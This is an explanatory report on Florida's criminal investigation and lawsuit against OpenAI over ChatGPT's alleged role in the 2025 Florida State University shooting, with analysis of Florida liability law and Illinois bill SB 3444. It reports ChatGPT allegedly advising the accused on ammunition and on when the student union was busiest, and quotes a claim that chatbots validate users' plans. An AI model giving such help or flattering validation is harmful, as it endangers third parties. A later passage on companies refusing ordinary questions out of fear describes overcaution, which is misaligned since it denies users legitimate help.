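# Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI and the 2026 state bills on AI developers' liability

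## The shooting, the investigation and the legal terms

In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. A student accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier had consulted ChatGPT before the attack, and prosecutors wanted to know whether the company shared responsibility for the deaths. In the same months, Illinois lawmakers were considering bills on AI developers' obligations to the public when their systems contribute to large-scale harm. OpenAI and a rival developer, Anthropic, at first backed opposing bills, but by mid-May both supported SB 315. Both disputes concern what an AI company is responsible for, and to whom, when a person does serious harm with the help of its system, which American law has not settled.

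### The shooting and the accused

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire in and around the student union of Florida State University in Tallahassee. He killed Robert Morales, the campus dining director, and Tiru Chabba, an executive at a food-service company. A campus police officer shot and wounded the gunman about three minutes after the attack began. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student at the university and the stepson of a local sheriff's deputy. Investigators say the gun was his stepmother's former service weapon.

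A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies charges, concluded in May 2025 that Ikner had acted alone and picked his victims at random, and it identified no motive. It also found no reports of threats and no mental-health referrals in his school or college records, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *FSU police officer shot school shooting suspect while 'straddling' his motorcycle*. This finding matters to the later argument about the chatbot because, if nobody around Ikner saw a warning, his conversations with ChatGPT may be the main place where one appeared.

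Sources differ on the number of wounded. The Associated Press and the state of Florida, in its lawsuit, both give six. The grand jury counted five people taken to hospital, while the indictment has seven counts of attempted first-degree murder and two counts of murder, according to WTXL's *Grand jury indicts FSU shooting suspect on murder, attempted murder charges* (2025). These figures need not conflict, since a charge of attempted murder requires no injury and a hospital count can miss people with lesser wounds.

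Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. The court first set his trial for November 2025, then for March 2026, then for 19 October 2026 (Payne, 2025, *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed*, Associated Press). It has since postponed the trial to June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). So no jury has yet decided what Ikner did, and the evidence about ChatGPT has not been tested in court.

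### What he asked ChatGPT

Court filings list more than 200 AI messages among the evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. Prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised Ikner on which gun and ammunition to choose, and on when and where on campus he would find the most people, Jacksonville Today's *Attorney general investigates ChatGPT in FSU shooting* (2026) reports. Tampa Bay 28's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that in the hours before the attack he asked about suicide, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and how many victims it takes to draw media attention. He also asked how Florida punishes school shooters.

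OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" with information widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The company also says that after learning of the shooting, it found an account it believed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police.

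Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, objects that the chatbot answered Ikner's questions at all. He also argues that the questions should at least have prompted an alert to law enforcement, so that officers could judge the threat themselves, as WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports. OpenAI's reply addresses only the first complaint. If the answers were a web search away, the chatbot probably added little to what Ikner could have learned without it. But that has no bearing on whether OpenAI should have noticed one user's series of questions and told someone.

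A later case makes this second complaint hard to dismiss. In February 2026 an attacker in British Columbia killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the alleged shooter's account months earlier. Michigan Public, citing the Wall Street Journal, says some OpenAI staff were alarmed enough to consider alerting the police, but the company decided not to. Nothing comparable has become public about Ikner's account.

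Most of what the public knows about the Florida chats comes from people with a stake in the outcome. The state's lawsuit takes much of its account of them from a separate complaint by one victim's widow. Jack Campbell, the local prosecutor handling the murder case against Ikner, confirmed to Tampa Bay 28 that there is evidence concerning ChatGPT but declined to discuss it outside the courtroom.

### Florida's three actions

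Florida has taken three actions against OpenAI, which news reports often conflate. On 9 April 2026, Uthmeier announced a general inquiry covering child safety, national security and the shooting. On 21 April, the Office of Statewide Prosecution, which works under him, opened the criminal investigation to determine whether OpenAI was a principal in the shooting. Florida law treats anyone who commits a crime, or who aids, abets or counsels it, as a principal, and all principals are equally guilty. On 1 June, Uthmeier filed a civil lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over what the state calls a deceptively marketed and dangerous product.

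Prosecutors began the criminal investigation by ordering OpenAI to hand over documents. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists them: the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, every change to those policies between March 2024 and April 2026, and organizational charts. The requests concern the company's decisions more than what the chatbot said, which prosecutors already had.

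The investigation was still under way in September 2026, when Uthmeier said his office was looking into how much executives had known and how closely they were involved. He had conceded at the outset that he was entering "uncharted territory". Uthmeier, a Republican appointed by the governor, was running that autumn to keep his post. That may partly explain the volume of his statements, but it doesn't affect whether his legal theory is sound.

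In late September, Uthmeier asked for an injunction, a court order to stop certain conduct, in the civil case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Private plaintiffs have filed their own lawsuits over the shooting in federal court.

### Criminal and civil liability

Criminal liability means punishment by the state. Only a prosecutor can bring the case, and the prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, usually including what the defendant knew or intended. A convicted person can go to prison. A company can also be prosecuted, but as Uthmeier put it, you "can't lock up a company behind bars"; the usual penalties are fines and court supervision. The people who run the company can also be charged individually if the evidence implicates them.

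In a civil case, the injured person, or the family of someone who died, usually sues for money and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the plaintiff suffered a real loss. Causation will be the hardest to prove in a case like this one, because the gunman made his own decision to shoot after the chatbot answered him.

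The state can also bring civil cases. Florida's suit rests partly on its consumer-protection statute, which lets a court impose penalties and issue injunctions. Some statutes include a private right of action, which lets injured people sue, while others leave enforcement entirely to officials. Much of the bargaining over AI bills is about whether to include a private right of action.

The same event can lead to both a criminal case and a civil case, with different results. In 1995 a California jury acquitted the former football player O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury held him liable for the same deaths. If Florida never charges OpenAI, or charges it and loses, the civil suits can continue.

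### Four standards of fault

The standard of fault determines how much a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove about the defendant's conduct. Four standards recur in the debate over AI, and a dog owner can illustrate all of them.

Suppose a dog bites a neighbor. If the owner set the dog on the neighbor so that it would bite, the owner acted with *intent*. If the owner knew the dog had already bitten two people and still let it run loose in a crowded park, that is *recklessness*, the conscious disregard of a serious risk. If the owner forgot to latch the gate and never thought about the dog biting anyone, that is *negligence*, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Under *strict liability*, the owner must pay even if the fence was sound, the gate was latched and the dog dug its way out, because the victim does not need to prove intent, recklessness or negligence. Florida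 applies strict liability to dog bites, with some exceptions, even if the dog had never shown signs of viciousness.

Each standard requires different evidence. To prove recklessness, a lawyer must show what the defendant actually knew, which in a company means using emails, test results and warnings from staff. To prove negligence, the lawyer must compare what the defendant did with what a careful company would have done, so experts and industry practice matter more. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove knowledge or carelessness, but must still prove that the thing caused the harm and, if it is a product, normally that it was defective.

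Uthmeier's description of his investigation mixes these standards without distinguishing them. He told reporters that his office would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Carrying on despite a known danger is recklessness, while failing to do what one should have done is negligence, which is usually not enough for a serious crime. He was also describing recklessness when he added that people must answer for it if they knew such events might take place and "still turned to profit". None of his statements suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen.

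The civil suit's ten counts include negligence, gross negligence (a more extreme lack of care) and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The consumer-protection statute reserves its penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for "willful" conduct. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), a violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The "should have known" part of that test is close to negligence, even though "willful" sounds like intent.

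### Why lawmakers treat catastrophes separately

The Illinois bills set separate rules for catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or damage on the order of a billion dollars. The shooting killed two people, so the case that drew so much attention to developers' liability falls outside the harms those bills mainly address.

One problem with relying on lawsuits is that the losses may exceed anything the company can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected cost to the public is $100 million a year. Because a court can take no more than the company has, the company's own expected cost is only $10 million a year. If it considers only its own finances, it has no reason to spend more than that each year on removing the danger. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The threat of a lawsuit then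 deters too little, and the victims go largely uncompensated even if they win. The state's complaint puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, but that figure reflects investors' view of the company's prospects and could collapse after a catastrophe, just as the claims came in.

The other reason is that no court has tried a case over a catastrophe caused by AI. It is uncertain which standard of fault would apply, or how a jury would divide the blame between a developer and the person who misused its model. Insurers have no past claims on which to base their prices. The law is unsettled even for harm on a smaller scale. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was asking a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product. Some lawmakers conclude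 from this uncertainty that developers need to know in advance where their liability stops, while others conclude that the state should impose duties before harm occurs, since a lawsuit afterwards may come too late to help.

### The four positions

Florida's prosecutors are exploring criminal responsibility, under which a company or its executives could face charges as principals when their chatbot helps someone commit a crime. Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI at first supported, offered a conditional liability shield, which frees a developer from liability for mass harm if it meets the statute's conditions. SB 315 relies on disclosure and outside audits. Supporters of this approach want the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents and let independent auditors check their work. Advocates of product liability would treat a chatbot much like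 a car or a power tool, so that the maker pays when a defect in the design or warnings injures someone.

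## The case for holding the company criminally responsible

When Uthmeier opened the criminal investigation in April 2026, he said his prosecutors had read Ikner's chat logs and told him that "if it was a person on the other end of that screen", they would charge that person with murder, Michigan Public reports. Florida law punishes someone who helps with a murder as severely as the murderer. Uthmeier argues that a company shouldn't escape that rule just because software, rather than an employee, answered the customer.

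Suppose OpenAI had hired people to answer questions by text message. A customer asks one of them how Florida punishes school shooters, and the employee also tells him which ammunition fits his gun and when the student union is busiest. Detectives would want to talk to that employee, and also to the employer if it had trained its staff to answer whatever customers asked. OpenAI automated the job, controls how the software behaves and collects the revenue. Uthmeier said in September that a company in that position "is not a bystander", according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

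A prosecution can also do things that a suit for damages can't. A company can budget for damages or insure against them, but a conviction marks it as a criminal, and prosecutors can charge its executives as well. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says that a conviction could do serious damage to a company's reputation even if the sentence were modest. He was speaking to the news agency AFP, whose report appeared as Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?*

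Uthmeier has acknowledged that he isn't certain OpenAI is criminally liable under existing law. Its liability depends mainly on Florida's rule about people who help with crimes.

### The principals statute

Section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes covers anyone who commits a crime or who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" it (Florida Senate, *Principal in first degree*, 2024). It applies to a helper only if someone commits or attempts the crime, but the helper need not be present.

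Florida's standard jury instruction requires the helper to have intended the crime, although the statute doesn't mention the helper's state of mind. The Florida District Court of Appeal quoted the instruction in full in *Hayes v. State* (2013). It requires that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was meant to, and did, "incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise" the other person to commit the crime. The appeal was about a different phrase in the instruction, and the court held that the instruction was consistent with the statute. A prosecutor therefore has to prove an underlying crime, an act of help or advice, and intent.

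Prosecutors should have little trouble proving the underlying crime. Ikner has not yet been tried, but the statute requires only that someone committed or attempted the offense, not that anyone has been convicted of it. The state could therefore try OpenAI first, but it has practical reasons to wait. It would have to prove the murders to OpenAI's jury and would expose much of its evidence before Ikner's trial. It would also be arguing that a chatbot had counseled Ikner, and his lawyers could repeat that argument when they ask a jury to spare his life.

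Whether ChatGPT gave help or advice depends on the chat logs. At his April press conference, Uthmeier said the chatbot had told Ikner which ammunition went with which gun and whether a gun would be useful at short range, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter*. Such answers are advice in the ordinary sense of the word. Ikner also asked when the student union would be busiest, according to The College Fix's *Accusations grow over ChatGPT's possible role in Florida State U. shooting*, and the attack began in and around the union shortly before noon. If the answer matches the time he chose, prosecutors can argue that he relied on it.

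OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT's answers were factual and publicly available is only a partial defense on this element. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the attack would have failed without the chatbot, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if the robber could have escaped another way. Nor would it be enough for OpenAI to show that ChatGPT never encouraged Ikner, because the instruction lists "assist" and "encourage" as alternatives. The reply does help OpenAI argue that the assistance was slight, and a jury might hesitate to call it assistance at all.

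The state's case would still be much stronger if the logs showed ChatGPT approving of Ikner's plans, since the answers Uthmeier has described in public are mostly factual. John Banzhaf, a law professor, told The College Fix that most AI programs are built to support and validate whatever the user proposes, even suicide or murder.

Intent is a serious problem for the theory. A gun-shop clerk who explains ammunition to a customer he finds unsettling may be careless, even callous, but he is not a principal in a later murder unless he intended it to happen. Florida courts have repeatedly held that merely knowing about a crime does not make someone a principal in it. The comparison with a person on the other end of the screen therefore assumes intent, the element that is hardest to prove. A jury could infer a human helper's intent from his tone, motives and relationship with the killer, but the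 answers alone might not be enough to convict even a human being.

*Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026), by two lawyers at Jones Walker, also treats intent as the central problem. The law does not attribute a state of mind to software, they write, so the question is what the developer had in mind. They name three possibilities: the developer meant the system to help with wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. Only the first clearly satisfies the instruction on principals, which requires a conscious intent that the shooting take place. Knowledge and recklessness fall short of that, though they can support other charges.

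OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool, which hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes, helps it most on the question of intent. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their services. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and the court required evidence that they had consciously taken part in the wrongdoing. That was a civil case under a federal statute, so it doesn't bind a Florida criminal court. Prosecutors could also point out that ChatGPT composes a new answer to each user's question, while the platforms mostly carried and recommended other people's posts. That makes ChatGPT's help more direct, but it doesn't establish the missing intent.

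### How a company commits a crime

A company can act only through people, so the law holds it responsible for crimes its employees commit on its behalf. Under the usual rule in Florida, the employee's act must be part of the job and further the company's business, and the company must have authorized it or gone along with it. If a plant manager dumps waste in a river to save on disposal fees, and the directors know and say nothing, the company is guilty along with the manager.

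At first sight, ChatGPT's answers meet these conditions fairly well. OpenAI built the chatbot to answer questions and earns money from it. If managers knew that it gave tactical advice to people who sounded dangerous, and left it running unchanged, a prosecutor could argue that they had accepted this behavior.

But the rule transfers guilt from an employee to the company, and here there may be no guilty employee. In the river example, the same manager had criminal intent and did the dumping. In this case, ChatGPT produced the answers, but under the law it can't have criminal intent. OpenAI's engineers and managers can, but they didn't write the answers, and no public evidence indicates that any of them knew of Ikner before the attack.

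The well-known corporate prosecutions don't have this gap. Prothom Alo lists Purdue Pharma, which recently received more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties over the opioid crisis, along with Volkswagen's emissions cheating, Pfizer's promotion of the drug Bextra and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In each case, executives, salespeople or engineers made the decisions. Tokson finds the Florida case so tricky because it was "a product that encouraged this crime".

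Some federal courts have let prosecutors combine what different employees knew. At OpenAI, one employee might have known that the chatbot would discuss crowded places, and another that some users were planning violence. Together, that knowledge could show that the company understood the danger. It can't show that the company wanted anyone shot if no employee did.

Courts have also been slow to hold companies guilty of violent crimes. An opinion in *State Ex Rel. Losey v. Willard*, a 1951 Florida Supreme Court gambling case, describes corporations as "generally immune" from prosecution for offenses involving personal violence. It also notes that at least one court, in New Jersey, had allowed a railroad company to be indicted for involuntary manslaughter. Florida prosecutors later tried something similar.

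### Manslaughter

In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, after a fire among oxygen generators in the hold. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had handled the generators. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Florida charged the company three years later with 110 counts of third-degree murder and 110 counts of manslaughter. Neither charge requires an intent to kill, and third-degree murder in Florida covers some unintended killings that happen during another felony.

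No jury decided those charges. SabreTech pleaded no contest to a charge involving hazardous material, and its parent company gave $500,000 to an airline safety group and a local charity, according to CBS News. The case shows that a Florida prosecutor can charge a company with homicide without claiming that it wanted anyone to die, but it is weak evidence of whether such a charge would succeed at trial.

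For OpenAI, the closest equivalent would be manslaughter by "culpable negligence", which Florida courts treat as far worse than ordinary carelessness and close to recklessness. That standard fits Uthmeier's remarks about executives who may have known of the danger and carried on for profit. Experts consulted by AFP also thought negligence and recklessness were the most plausible grounds for a charge, but said such charges are often misdemeanors. Manslaughter in Florida, however, is a felony, and individuals convicted of it can go to prison.

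The difficulty then shifts from intent to causation, because Ikner himself decided to shoot, whereas the harm in the ValuJet case came from oxygen generators, not from another person's decision. Prosecutors would reply that another person's act doesn't break the chain of causation if the defendant could foresee it. OpenAI has policies on users who threaten violence, which suggests that it foresaw such users. But foreseeing that someone will misuse a product is much less specific than foreseeing this attack, and a jury would have to decide how specific the foresight must be.

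So prosecutors need to prove more than that OpenAI recklessly gave modest assistance. If they charge the company as a principal, they can rely on modest assistance but must prove that someone at the company wanted the crime. If they charge manslaughter, recklessness may be enough, but they must show that the company's conduct caused the deaths.

In both cases, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP. Tokson thinks a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that OpenAI recognized the risks and perhaps didn't take them seriously enough. He says a conviction without them is possible in theory but would be difficult.

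### What the subpoenas asked for

The subpoenas that prosecutors issued in April, ordering OpenAI to hand over documents, look like a first step toward finding such evidence. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, prosecutors wanted OpenAI's policies and the changes to them, a list of all employees working on ChatGPT with their titles or roles, and organizational charts for 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025, the day of the shooting. Prosecutors could use these records to work out which rules applied on a given day and who was in charge of them. They would need names to go much further, since a company's guilt depends on its people.

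Ramsden and Loring compare the request with the evidence in a recent civil case against Meta in New Mexico. Jurors heard that Meta had received repeated warnings about harm to children on its platforms, had kept the design choices that contributed to it, and had misrepresented the platforms' safety to the public. The jury found Meta liable. Ramsden and Loring think Florida is looking for similar evidence that OpenAI knew of risks, made design decisions despite them, and gave public assurances inconsistent with them.

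The April list would not produce that record by itself, because it includes no emails, safety-test results or reports by staff who reviewed worrying accounts. Recklessness depends on what employees knew was happening, and written policies show only what OpenAI told them to do. SabreTech's manual mentioned hazardous materials, but several of its employees testified that they had never been trained to handle them, CBS News reported. Evidence of a similar gap between policy and practice at OpenAI would help prosecutors more than any policy document.

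The policies could also help the defense. A detailed procedure for handling threats shows that OpenAI foresaw the danger, but also that it tried to deal with it. If OpenAI had no procedure, a jury might consider the company careless, but the lack of a procedure alone would not prove recklessness. In September Uthmeier said his office expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

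### The University of South Florida killings

Later in April, Uthmeier widened the investigation to include the killings of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body, possessing a firearm and whether neighbors could hear a gunshot, The Capitolist reports. He allegedly used ChatGPT in the days before the killings, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*. The timing matters because, under Florida law, someone who helps before a crime can be a principal to it, while helping only afterwards is a separate offense.

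The second case strengthens the argument about what OpenAI knew. By the time the students died in 2026, OpenAI had already reported Ikner's suspected account to the police, so an executive could hardly claim never to have heard of a user consulting ChatGPT before a killing. That claim would have been more believable in April 2025. If prosecutors rely on recklessness, the later killings may suit their case better than the shooting that started the investigation.

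Even so, knowing that a few users out of hundreds of millions will turn violent is different from knowing that a particular user is dangerous. What OpenAI's staff reportedly knew before the British Columbia attack is closer to the second kind of knowledge. Florida can't prosecute killings in Canada, but its prosecutors might use the episode as evidence of what OpenAI had learned by early 2026.

OpenAI has since said that it is changing how it refers accounts to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it was also working on policies to warn law enforcement about high-risk conversations in certain cases. In an April statement quoted by the news network States Newsroom, the company said it would prioritize safety "while balancing privacy and other civil liberties". These plans are a reasonable answer to what the company should do from now on, but they don't settle what its staff knew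 before the killings.

### Free speech and the duty to report

A prosecution would also raise constitutional questions. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, says the two core issues in the Florida cases are whether liability for a chatbot's output would improperly restrict free expression, and whether providers have a duty to identify likely misuse and users with bad motives.

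On the first issue, the First Amendment protects a good deal of dangerous information, such as a chemistry textbook that a bomber happens to read, but the protection has limits. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI would not concede this, so the free-speech question would depend on whether prosecutors could prove intent.

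It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Orlando declined in May 2025 to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage. Her ruling let most of the claims go ahead, but it came in a civil case and other judges need not follow it.

OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for material that other people provide. The law makes an exception for federal criminal prosecutions but not for state ones. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own model composes, and prosecutors would say that it does not protect OpenAI here because ChatGPT's answers came from the company itself.

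Uthmeier also complains that OpenAI should have alerted the police, but failing to act is usually a crime only if the law imposed a duty to act, and people generally have no duty to report a stranger's plans. Ramsden and Loring think the investigation may help clarify whether AI companies have such a duty. They also note that courts have been wary of duties that would force companies to monitor everyone or suppress lawful but disturbing speech.

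Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot on a given day and one in 100,000 writes something alarming. The company would have to assess 3,000 conversations that day, nearly all of them from novelists, hunters, worried parents and people in a bad mood. A legislature could account for this when writing a reporting duty, for example by limiting it to specific and credible threats. A jury would probably find it harder to do so after a murder, because it would see only the one conversation that mattered.

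### Penalties under existing law

Even a conviction might cost OpenAI very little in fines. First-degree murder is a capital felony in Florida, punishable by death or life in prison, neither of which can apply to a company. The state's general provision on fines applies to offenses "other than a capital felony", according to the Florida Senate's *Fines* (2016), so a company convicted as a principal in the two murders might face no fine under that provision.

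Under Florida's fixed limits, any fines for the seven counts of attempted murder or the two counts of manslaughter would be trivial for OpenAI. The highest fixed limit is $15,000, for what Florida calls a life felony, according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 775.083*, so seven fines would total at most $105,000. The limit for manslaughter is $10,000 per count, or $20,000 for two.

A court can impose a higher fine, up to double the offender's gain from the crime or double the victim's financial loss. OpenAI's gain from one user's account would be tiny, but the victims' losses could be large. If their medical bills and lost earnings came to $3 million, the limit would rise to $6 million. OpenAI could easily pay that too. Under existing law, the main threats from a conviction are damage to a company's reputation and the risk to individual executives.

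### The September proposal

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier called for a new law that would let prosecutors charge companies when their chatbots take part in crimes. Florida's earlier legislation on AI and crime had mostly targeted people who misuse the technology. In March, for example, the state made it a second-degree felony to create child sexual abuse material with AI.

The proposed law would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI product, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings (Reynolds, 2026, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*). Making a system available to users in Florida would count, according to State AG Report. Uthmeier said the law might also apply to social media companies that use AI in ways that lead to crimes, FOX 13 News reports.

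The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitors, who are outsiders that check whether a convicted company is changing its behavior. Uthmeier also raised the possibility of suspending a convicted company's business in Florida. A monitor with access to safety decisions, or the loss of the Florida market, would matter far more to a company like OpenAI than the fines available now.

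The proposal would fill other gaps too. If the offense were defined by what the chatbot did and who had "practical control" over it, prosecutors would no longer need to find a guilty employee and transfer that employee's guilt to the company. Companies would also find it harder to avoid responsibility by putting the model in one subsidiary and the app in another, because prosecutors could look at who actually set the safety rules.

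It is impossible to tell whether the proposal would also solve the problem of intent, because Uthmeier's office published no bill text and didn't specify how much knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove, according to The Capitolist. If prosecutors had to prove that a company intended the crime, they would rarely succeed, and OpenAI would be about as safe from conviction as it is now. If they had to prove recklessness, the Florida State case would depend on what they found in the company's internal records. If they had to prove nothing about the company's state of mind, OpenAI could be guilty whenever ChatGPT gave a criminal useful help, however good its safeguards were.

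Reynolds summarizes the plan as making any company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that "participates in a crime". Read literally, that is strict liability. American legislatures use strict liability for some regulatory offenses, such as selling contaminated food, where the penalties are usually modest. Courts are much more reluctant to read strict liability into serious crimes. The news summary is also weak evidence of what the bill would require, because nobody had drafted the bill yet.

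The word "participates" is just as uncertain. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) describes a law about products that people use "to facilitate" crimes, while States Newsroom refers to chatbots that "engage in" criminal activity. A map app facilitates a burglary if the burglar uses it to find the house, but few people would say the app engaged in the crime. A law covering everything that facilitates a crime would apply to almost any useful program. A law covering only chatbots that carry out part of a crime, for example by sending fraudulent messages, might not apply to the answers Ikner received.

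### Objections to the proposal

The most serious objection is to punishing companies without proof of fault. Criminal punishment carries a moral judgment that paying compensation doesn't. A company that tested its chatbot carefully, blocked most dangerous requests and was then fooled by a determined user may reasonably owe the victims money, but it is hard to say the company deserves a conviction. Uthmeier could meet this objection by requiring proof of recklessness.

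Another objection is that the law might cover too many businesses. A furniture store that puts a licensed chatbot on its website could be said to distribute an AI system, although it had no part in training the model. State AG Report says at one point that the law would apply to companies that "own, control, distribute, and profit from" a system. The store would not be covered if a company had to do all four, but it could be if any one were enough. Developers that release models for anyone to download would raise a harder question, because they control the design and training, but other people control the deployment and can often remove the safety settings.

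A company that risked suspension in a state of more than 20 million people would probably also become very cautious. It might refuse ordinary questions about hunting, medicine or crime fiction, and report many harmless users to the police. That would be a real drawback, though not a decisive one. Companies already refuse some requests and report some users, and a clear statute could specify which requests to refuse and which users to report. If the statute left a word like "participates" undefined and stated no standard of fault, companies would have to guess, and they would risk less by being too cautious than by not being cautious enough.

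Garrett objects more broadly that prosecutions cannot replace regulation by Congress and the federal government, which he described to AFP as "a much more sensible system". A prosecution addresses one past crime and depends on which cases a prosecutor chooses, while a regulator can set the same rules for every company before anyone is hurt. Uthmeier answers that waiting is dangerous, and said in September that "it will be too late" if the state doesn't act now. The two approaches can coexist, as they do in environmental law, which has both permits and criminal penalties. But those penalties often depend on rules about what a company may discharge, while AI companies still mostly set their own rules for what a chatbot may say to a dangerous user.

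A new law could not apply to the Florida State shooting, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish conduct under a criminal law that did not exist when the conduct took place. Any charges from the April investigation would have to rest on the statutes in force in 2025, and any over the University of South Florida killings on the law as it stood in 2026.

The proposal faces political obstacles too. Uthmeier said he had spoken to several interested lawmakers, but without a special session, the legislature cannot consider a bill until its regular session begins in March 2027. Earlier in 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis asked the legislature for an "AI bill of rights" limiting how companies use AI in consumer products. Lawmakers did not pass it after President Trump opposed it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

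Uthmeier's office had not drafted the bill when he announced the plan in September. By early December 2026, no text was publicly available, and there were no reports that a legislator had filed a bill for the 2027 session. There were also no reports of criminal charges against OpenAI or its employees.

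## The case for a conditional liability shield

While Florida's prosecutors were looking for grounds to charge OpenAI with a crime, Illinois legislators were considering a bill that would have protected it from some civil lawsuits. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, a developer that published its safety plans would not be liable for a catastrophe involving its AI model unless it had caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. Cunningham presented the bill on 9 April to the Senate's AI and social media subcommittee, which he chairs. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI.

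For developers that met its conditions, SB 3444 would have blocked claims by victims of the largest AI disasters, mainly those for negligence but also any based on strict liability. The text doesn't limit the word "liable" to civil cases, but most serious criminal charges would have survived because they require intent or recklessness.

### Which models and which harms

The Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A chip performing a quadrillion operations per second would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^26, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

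Wired thought the definition would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The European Union's strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

The shield applied only to what the bill calls critical harm. The model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. That included crimes of intent, recklessness or negligence, as well as helping or soliciting someone else's crime.

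If a terrorist group makes a nerve agent with a model's help and injures 150 people, that is critical harm through a weapon. If an AI agent managing a company's network attacks a rival's power plants on its own initiative and does $2 billion of damage, that is critical harm through the model's own conduct. But if a human hacker directs the same attack step by step, the damage is neither kind of critical harm, so the developer gets no shield.

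### What a developer had to do

A developer could qualify by publishing two documents. The first was a safety and security protocol, which had to summarize seven things:

- how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms
- what results would count as dangerous, and what it might do about them
- its safeguards and how it judges whether they work
- whether and how it uses outside assessors
- its cybersecurity, including how it protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models
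- how it watches for harm after release and would respond
- how it decides that a model needs further assessment

The second was a transparency report, published when the model came out, with a summary of the test results and the steps taken to deal with any risks.

These conditions were light. A "high-level summary" was enough for the protocol, and the developer could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. It had to say whether it used outside assessors, but it didn't have to use any. It had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a developer that published a plan for monitoring users and then neglected it after release might have kept its protection, unless the neglect was reckless. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it expected no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model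 it had already evaluated in a similar way.

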